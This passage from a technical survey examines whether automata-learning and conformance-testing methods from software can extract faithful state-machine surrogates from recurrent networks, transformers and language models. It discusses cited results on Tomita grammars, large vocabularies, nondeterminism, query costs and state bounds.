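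Wickramasinghe and colleagues report the comparisons separately. They used 27 languages and scored the models on all sequences of up to 15 symbols, or up to 10 for languages with three symbols. Some of their results show how far the answers can differ:

| Network | Training language | Network and language | Automaton and network | Automaton and language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | even number of 0s and of 1s | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
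| GRU | contains 00 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| LSTM | fifth symbol from the end is 1 | 0.99 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| LSTM | contains 11 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The automaton in the first row describes the language poorly but is an excellent surrogate for the network, which had learned a different rule. The scores suggest that the network accepted sequences of even length. About a sixth of the sequences have an even number of each symbol, and a third have even length. A network that accepted every sequence of even length would therefore have an accuracy of 0.83, and half the sequences it accepted would be in the language, exactly the figures Wickramasinghe and colleagues report. That rule needs only two states, but the extracted automaton has four, so the network may depart from the rule on a few sequences.

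The automaton extracted from the GRU in the second row has the opposite problem. It is closer to the language than the network is, so it leaves out most of the network's errors. This makes it useful for recovering the rule behind the training data, but a poor predictor of the network where the network departs from that rule.

The third network had learned its language almost perfectly, but extraction failed. The smallest DFA for this language has 32 states, one for each combination of the last five symbols, and the learner had found only 28 when time ran out. The score in the last column alone would not show whether the error came from the network or the extraction.

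Accuracy can also hide a failure when a language accepts very few sequences. One LSTM had to accept sequences of at least three 0s followed by an even number of 1s. Its accuracy was 0.93, but only about 1% of the sequences it accepted were correct. The automaton extracted from it scored 0.99 against the language, but one that rejected every sequence would have scored higher.

### Why the Tomita grammars flatter every method

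The usual benchmark for extraction is a set of seven small languages that Masaru Tomita published in 1982. Each uses two symbols, 0 and 1, and none needs an automaton with more than five states. Examples are sequences of only 1s, repetitions of the string 10, and sequences without three 0s in a row. The region-based method, random sampling and state merging all recover the seven languages, so success on them is weak evidence that one method is better than another.

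Almost any kind of search can cover languages this small. For a five-state hypothesis over two symbols, a W-method suite that allows for five extra states has at most 2,540 tests, which Khmelnitsky and colleagues' networks could have processed in about a second. The bracket language has 28 symbols, so the same allowance would require nearly 500 million different middle parts for the tests.

Researchers also tend to choose networks that have learned the languages well. When Weiss and colleagues trained a network on the sixth grammar, it reached only 78% accuracy, so they repeated the training until they got a perfect network. Choosing such networks is reasonable in a study of extraction, but it removes most of the difference between the network and the language. L* builds the smallest automaton that fits the answers so far, and for a well-trained network that is usually the automaton for the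 training language itself. The method can stop there and score perfectly without having searched for the kind of rare error found in the e-mail and digit networks.

Some of the seven languages are also easy to approximate. In the 2018 experiments, only 14 of the 613 training sequences for the first grammar belonged to the language, so an automaton that rejected everything would have classified 97.7% of them correctly.

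## Which assumptions hold for neural networks

Small recurrent networks trained on formal languages are about the easiest neural networks to extract models from. A language model, by contrast, has a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens (words and word fragments), and nobody wrote down the rules it follows. The software methods assume that a small state machine can describe the system, that its alphabet is small, that the tester can reset it and get repeatable answers quickly, and that the hypothesis lacks only a few of the system's states. Whether the methods work for language models depends on how well these assumptions hold.

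### A small state machine

Any recurrent network on a real computer has finitely many states, because the computer stores each number with a fixed number of bits. Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025), in *Transformers are Inherently Succinct*, note that $D$ hidden numbers of $b$ bits each give at most $2^{bD}$ states. For 50 numbers of 32 bits, the limit is $2^{1600}$, which is too large to help a tester, as is the limit of $2^{8192}$ states for a chip with one kilobyte of memory. A transformer that reads a limited number of tokens accepts only finitely many sequences, so some DFA matches it exactly too. For both kinds of network, the practical question is whether a small DFA matches exactly.

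Adriaensen and Maene (2024), in *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples*, tried this with one-layer transformers. They trained three transformers on each of seven regular languages over 0 and 1, with 10,000 sequences of 32 symbols. After every symbol, the transformer had to predict a target machine's state. They extracted machines with the region-based search of Weiss and colleagues. A transformer doesn't pass a hidden state from symbol to symbol, so they grouped its activations just before the final output step instead.

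On the six languages that these transformers could learn, the method recovered the target machine in 17 of 18 runs, usually within 0.3 seconds. The search reached its 30-second limit in the remaining run, which was on a language that one of the transformers had learned badly.

A recovered target machine may still differ from the transformer, so Adriaensen and Maene compared the two on sequences of 100 symbols, about three times the training length. These are some of the averages over three runs:

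| Language | Target machine recovered | Agreement on the last ten symbols | Symbols before the first disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves along a row of two squares | 3 of 3 | 100% | none found |
| Moves along a row of three squares | 3 of 3 | 95% | 77 |
| Brackets nested at most two deep | 3 of 3 | 100% | 45 |
| Parity (an odd number of 1s) | 2 of 3 | 50% | 18 |

For the row of three squares, the extracted machine matched the language exactly but did not reproduce the errors that the transformers made on long sequences. The search explores short sequences first, and in these runs it accepted the machine before reaching any of those errors.

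This can fail badly, as it did for parity. The transformers made their first mistake after 17 symbols on average and did no better than chance at the end of long sequences. In two of the three runs, the search still returned the correct two-state parity machine in under a quarter of a second, and in the third it timed out. Over the three runs, the extracted machines predicted the transformers' late answers about as well as random guessing would.

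A complete test suite would probably have missed this error too. For the two-state parity machine and $k = 5$, the W-method needs no test longer than seven symbols, and the transformers were usually right on sequences that short. A single random sequence of 100 symbols has about an even chance of revealing it. Some programs also fail only on long inputs, but networks trained on short inputs commonly do, so it makes sense to include tests well beyond the training length.

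A small machine can also fit a transformer that has learned the wrong language. Adriaensen and Maene trained some transformers only on sequences that belong to the language. Such sequences never reach a *garbage state*, from which no continuation can lead to acceptance. For the language of sequences containing only 1s, the resulting transformers got all of the last ten positions wrong on the test set. The extracted machines, which had no garbage state either, agreed with them everywhere. Here the extracted machines were more informative than the test score, because they showed what the transformers had learned instead.

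Zhang, Wei and Sun (2024), in *Automata Extraction from Transformers*, first train a recurrent network to imitate the transformer's answers and internal vectors, then run L* on the recurrent network. This produces two approximations of the transformer, the recurrent network and the extracted automaton, and either can be wrong. Adriaensen and Maene consider the recurrent network redundant because a transformer that recognises a regular language must in some way compute the state for each sequence. The search can therefore use the transformer's own activations.

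The extra step makes errors hard to trace. For the language of binary numbers divisible by 3, which a three-state machine can recognise, Zhang and colleagues extracted a machine with about 30 states that agreed with the transformer on only 69% of sequences. They take its size as a sign that the transformer had memorised long patterns. But the recurrent network agreed with the transformer on only 65% of sequences, so some of the extra states may come from the recurrent network.

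Their figures for parity are even harder to interpret. The recurrent network agreed with the transformer on 49.9% of sequences, yet the DFA extracted from the recurrent network agreed with the transformer on 99.6%. If both figures are right, the DFA and the network it came from must disagree about half the time. The transformer was right on 50.1% of a balanced data set, so perhaps it gave nearly every sequence the same answer, in which case a one-state DFA could match it on nearly every sequence.

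### A small alphabet

Most of the software studies used fewer than 100 input symbols. Suppose a hypothesis for a language model has only ten states, and the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens. The W-method combines each of the ten access sequences with every middle part of up to $k+1$ tokens. For $k = 1$, this gives

$$10 \cdot (1 + 50{,}000 + 50{,}000^2) \approx 2.5 \times 10^{10}$$

tests, before we multiply by the number of distinguishing words. The same calculation for a smaller alphabet shows how much depends on the vocabulary:

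| Extra states $k$ | 20 symbols | 50,000 tokens | Time for 50,000 tokens at 3,100 tests a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 210 | 500,010 | under 3 minutes |
| 1 | 4,210 | 25 billion | 93 days |
| 2 | 84,210 | $1.25 \times 10^{15}$ | almost 13,000 years |

The speed is roughly that of Khmelnitsky and colleagues' small recurrent networks. A large language model would probably be slower on the same hardware.

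A large input alphabet is much less of a problem for learning than for testing. A ten-state machine with 50,000 inputs has 500,000 transitions, and on protocol models L# needed between one and four membership queries per transition. If that ratio holds for networks, the learner needs at most about two million queries. This estimate grows linearly with the number of tokens, whereas the size of the test suite grows with the $(k+1)$th power of that number.

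Methods that fill a complete table have the same difficulty. Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026), in *From Transformers to Weighted Automata*, describe a way to approximate a one-layer transformer by a weighted automaton. The method requires the model's output for every pair of a beginning and a continuation, up to a chosen length. With 50,000 tokens and a maximum length of one, the table already has about 2.5 billion entries. They also point out that a black-box verifier may have to query every sequence up to a given length to guarantee a property for all of them. They advise verifying networks on structured sets of inputs, such as those a small automaton can describe.

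The usual remedy in software is a mapper, which could turn groups of tokens into single symbols such as "digit" or "closing bracket". A protocol implementation usually has code that recognises message types, so two messages of the same type often take the same path. A mapper is riskier for a network, which represents each token by its own list of numbers and has no code to ensure that it treats similar tokens alike. For example, letters were interchangeable in the training language of the digit network that wrongly accepted `aca11`, so a mapper might send *b* for every letter. Tests through that mapper would send `bbb11` instead of `aca11`, and the network might respond differently to it.

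One way to get a small alphabet is to model steps larger than tokens. *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) builds compact state machines from records of language-model agents. The machines help predict an agent's next step and stop runs that are likely to fail. But the method learns passively and only from positive examples, so it has no counterexamples to correct a machine that accepts too many sequences.

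If the inputs are numbers, a surrogate can use ranges as its symbols. Slimi, Le Gall and Lemesle (2025), in *Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks*, do this with *lattice automata*, whose transitions have labels such as "any number from 0 to 10". Their method has four steps:

1. The user divides the possible inputs into a few classes, for example negative and non-negative numbers.
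2. The program runs the network on sample sequences and stores them in a tree. Inputs of the same class share a branch, labelled with the smallest range that contains them.
3. If two sequences pass through the same classes but the network gives them different answers, the division is too coarse and the user has to try a finer one.
4. Otherwise the program merges states that agree on acceptance and have similar hidden states in the network.

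Slimi and colleagues tested the method on the seven Tomita languages and on versions with real-number inputs. The extracted automata had one to four states and matched the networks perfectly in the tests. However, most methods handle these languages easily. Step 3 also detects a coarse division only if the samples happen to expose it, whereas an active learner could search for a pair of sequences that exposes it.

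Ranges don't suit a vocabulary directly, because a token's position in the vocabulary doesn't indicate its meaning. Lattice automata can also use ranges over vectors, so one could try grouping tokens by the vectors the network uses to represent them. Slimi and colleagues leave such real-world tasks to future work.

Some numerical rules compare values with one another, which fixed ranges can't express. *Synthesis and Verification of Register Automata over Data Sequences* (Hong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses register automata as surrogates for recurrent networks and transformers. One of the paper's rules accepts a series of prices if each peak is higher than the last peak and each trough is higher than the last trough. A program proposes automata by trial and error, compares each with the network on 600 random sequences, and accepts it only if the two disagree on at most 30. For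 a single check, passing gives 95% confidence that the automaton agrees with the network on at least 90% of inputs from the same distribution.

The program also looks for small changes to a sequence that reverse the surrogate's answer, and tries each change on the network. In 142 of 190 runs, it found a change that also reversed the network's answer. It discarded 1,837 changes that reversed only the surrogate's answer, so replaying the surrogate's predictions on the network is as necessary here as in black-box checking.

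### Structure that finite automata lack

Nested brackets need a richer model than a DFA. In *Learning of Tree Automata applied to Neural Language Acceptors*, da Silva and Yovine turn each sequence into a tree. An opening bracket gets two branches. The first holds the contents of the brackets, and the second starts with the matching closing bracket and continues with what follows. A *tree automaton* assigns states from the leaves upwards, so the same few rules work at any depth.

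Da Silva and Yovine build on a method that queries the network only about well-formed sequences and assumes that the network rejects all others. On a transformer trained to recognise balanced brackets, this method made 136 queries and produced two grammar rules that describe the language perfectly. Da Silva and Yovine then allowed queries about malformed sequences too. The transformer accepted the sequence in 9,535 of the 12,001 queries about malformed sequences. Some of the accepted sequences had too many opening brackets and others had too many closing ones.

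These figures don't mean that the transformer accepts 79% of all malformed sequences, because the learner concentrates on areas where it has found something unexpected, and different trees can represent the same sequence. But the two-rule grammar was a very poor surrogate for the transformer on malformed input, and the first method could not have revealed this. The larger tree automaton, with 53 states, recorded the transformer's behaviour on such input, although the grammar obtained from it still described only well-formed sequences.

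For language models, a different kind of regularity may be more useful than a finite number of states. *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models* (Golowich, Liu and Shetty, 2025) studies a table that closely resembles an observation table. Each row belongs to a history, each column to a continuation and a possible next token, and the entries are based on the logarithms of the model's probabilities. A system with finitely many states produces a table with finitely many different rows. Golowich and colleagues instead asked whether every row is roughly a weighted sum of a few basic rows, which would mean the table has approximately *low rank*.

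They found this pattern in a wide range of language models. One model's vocabulary has about 100,000 tokens, which makes a full table too large to store, so they kept only the 50 most likely tokens after each continuation. Experiments with 200 tokens, or with 50 chosen at random, gave similar results.

A model whose table has rank exactly $d$ works like a state machine whose state is a list of $d$ numbers. For each token, the machine multiplies the list by that token's matrix (which, in the general version, also depends on the token's position). It then uses another matrix to calculate the scores of the possible next tokens from the new list. Such a machine can treat every history differently and still have a compact description.

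Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025), in *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank*, then proved that an efficient algorithm can learn any model with approximately low rank by querying its next-token scores. The theorem doesn't quite cover real models, because it requires the approximation error to fall quickly as the rank $d$ increases. In a language model with about a billion parameters, the error fell only in proportion to about $1/d^{0.1}$, so halving it takes a rank about 1,000 times higher.

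Their guarantee is also closer to that of random sampling than to that of a complete test suite. It concerns the total difference between two probability distributions, so a model can satisfy it and still be wrong about sequences that the original almost never produces. Finding a rare dangerous response would require a different kind of test.

### Resets, repeatable answers and cost

Neural networks are easy to reset. The tester restores the initial hidden state of a recurrent network or starts a transformer with an empty context. The tester can also run many sequences at once, and can save the internal state after a shared beginning instead of recomputing it. This avoids delays such as waiting ten seconds for a service to respond or restarting a chip by hand.

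This applies to the network but not necessarily to a product built around it. An assistant may store notes between conversations or change files on a computer. A tester would then have to restore those notes and files too, and the reset could be incomplete, as Pferscher and Aichernig suspected it was in one Bluetooth chip.

A language model normally chooses each token at random according to the probabilities it assigns, so the same query can produce different texts. A tester who controls the model can avoid this by recording the probabilities or by always taking the most likely token (*greedy decoding*). Neither method makes the answers perfectly repeatable. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) compared 12 combinations of processor type, number of processors and batch size, and found that greedy decoding could produce different outputs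 across them.

The cause is rounding. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. Adding from left to right gives 100, because the computer rounds away each 0.4. Adding the two small numbers first gives 101. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) explains that the order of such additions can depend on how many users' requests the server processes together. If two tokens have almost equal scores, a tiny difference can change which one scores higher, and the texts diverge from there.

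On their own hardware, testers can fix the batch size and use higher numerical precision, which almost removed the variation in the 2025 experiments. *Stochastic CHAOS* also describes software that produces bit-for-bit identical results whatever else is in the batch. Customers of an online service usually control none of this. They can repeat queries and take the most common answer, but this may not help if the variation depends on the server's load and all the repeats run under the same load.

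*Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measures variation in token probabilities instead of in the text, because probabilities allow a finer analysis. If a learner stores token probabilities, two rows of its observation table could therefore differ slightly even if they belong to the same state. The learner then needs a tolerance, but too wide a tolerance will make it merge different states.

Neural networks usually compare well with devices on query time and price. The printer study of Smeenk and colleagues used about 60 million sequences, with roughly two billion input symbols in total. At 3,100 sequences a second, a small recurrent network could process that many sequences in about five and a half hours, somewhat less than the study took. At an illustrative price of one dollar per million tokens, processing two billion tokens with a large language model would cost $2,000.

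At the same price, complete testing soon becomes unaffordable. Any complete suite needs at least $n|I|^{k+1}$ inputs, which for ten states and 50,000 tokens would cost $25,000 for $k = 1$ and $1.25 billion for $k = 2$. Query time can also limit experiments, even on small transformers. Da Silva and Yovine raised the error rate they tolerated from 0.5% to 5% when they moved from simple test programs to a transformer, because of the time each query took.

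### Looking inside the network

Most software learners had access only to outputs, but anyone with a network's weights can read every activation. The region-based search already uses the activations, yet it still accepted a wrong machine on parity.

The network's scores could guide a search too. A program that only accepts or rejects a sequence doesn't show how close the sequence came to the other result. A network calculates a number and compares it with a threshold, so a tester can keep the sequences with scores closest to the threshold and alter those further. The fuzzer that Smetsers and colleagues used is similar, but it keeps inputs that reach new code.

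*Gradients*, which show how a small change in each internal number would affect the score, could suggest which tokens to replace. Tokens are discrete, so the search would have to replace whole tokens and check each result by running the network. None of the extraction studies described here used gradients to answer equivalence queries, so it remains a reasonable guess that they would help. A network could also contain an exception that barely affects the score until the whole sequence is present, like a program that compares a secret code in a single step.

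Two transformers can be much harder to compare than two state machines, so access to the weights doesn't allow the kind of final check that access to source code allowed in the printer study. Bergsträßer and colleagues prove that deciding whether two transformers accept the same sequences is EXPSPACE-complete, which makes it one of the hardest problems a computer can solve with memory exponential in the size of the input. In the worst case, the comparison is infeasible even for fairly small transformers.

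The proof concerns transformers with *unique hard attention*, a simplified design in which each position draws on exactly one other position. The paper leaves open whether transformers with the more usual kind of attention can describe languages as compactly. The result is also a worst-case one, so it doesn't rule out fast methods for particular networks, and the paper suggests looking for classes of transformers that are easier to verify.

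### A limit on the number of states

An engineer who knows a protocol may have reason to assume that a small $k$, the number of extra states, is enough for a complete test suite. Nobody designs the states of a trained network, so the engineer has no comparable knowledge for choosing $k$, and the network's size is a poor guide to it.

A small transformer may accept only very long sequences. Bergsträßer and colleagues construct a transformer for each number $n$, with size growing only polynomially in $n$. The $n$th transformer accepts some sequences, but none shorter than $2^{2^n}$ symbols, which is over 18 quintillion for $n = 6$. It checks whether the input is a complete record of a counter running through all its values, with every step correct. It can check each step by comparing nearby parts of the record, so it doesn't need to be large.

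A DFA that accepts at least one sequence accepts one shorter than its number of states. So the smallest DFA for the $n$th transformer has more than $2^{2^n}$ states. A learner would start with the one-state hypothesis that rejects everything, and this hypothesis would pass every test that anyone could run. This is a far more extreme case of the combination lock problem.

Bergsträßer and colleagues constructed these transformers by hand, and it is unclear whether training would ever produce one, so real language models may not contain such counters. Still, the constructions show that a tester can't infer a small $k$ from a transformer's small size, and I know of no other argument that would justify a particular $k$ for a large network.

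A tester can still get an exact guarantee by restricting the inputs. With 20 symbols there are about 3.4 million sequences of up to five symbols, and a network that handles 3,100 a second can process all of them in 18 minutes. If the surrogate agrees with the network on every one, it is exact for that set, however many states the network has. The guarantee doesn't cover longer sequences, and if the symbols stand for groups of tokens, it covers only the tokens that the mapper sent.

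### The assumptions side by side

In this table, "inferred" marks conclusions that follow from the evidence above but that no study cited here has tested directly.

| Assumption | Software | Neural networks | Consequence for surrogates |
|---|---|---|---|
| A small state machine describes the system | Often a good guess for protocols and controllers | True of small networks that have learned simple languages, but no faithful small machine found for parity | Test on sequences much longer than those used in training |
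| The alphabet is small | Usually under 100 symbols, with the help of a mapper | False for language models, which have tens of thousands of tokens | Group tokens or restrict the inputs, and check whether members of a group behave alike (inferred) |
| Resets are reliable | Often slow, sometimes incomplete | True of the network alone, doubtful for products with memory or tools (inferred) | Query the network directly where possible |
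| Answers are repeatable | Delays and lost messages cause variation | Nearly true on controlled hardware, less so through online services | Fix the numerical settings, and allow a tolerance when comparing probabilities (inferred) |
| Queries are cheap | From half a millisecond to many seconds each | Cheap for small networks and affordable in large numbers for many others (inferred) | Use the budget for longer and more varied tests (inferred) |
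| The tester sees only outputs | Usually true | False for anyone who has the weights | Use activations to find counterexamples, but don't treat a failed search as proof |
| At most $k$ states are missing | Sometimes plausible from knowledge of the design | No credible value for a large network (inferred) | A complete suite can find errors but can't establish equivalence (inferred) |
| Test inputs resemble those in use | Sometimes supported by logs, unsafe under attack | The same, with users free to type anything (inferred) | State the distribution along with any error rate |
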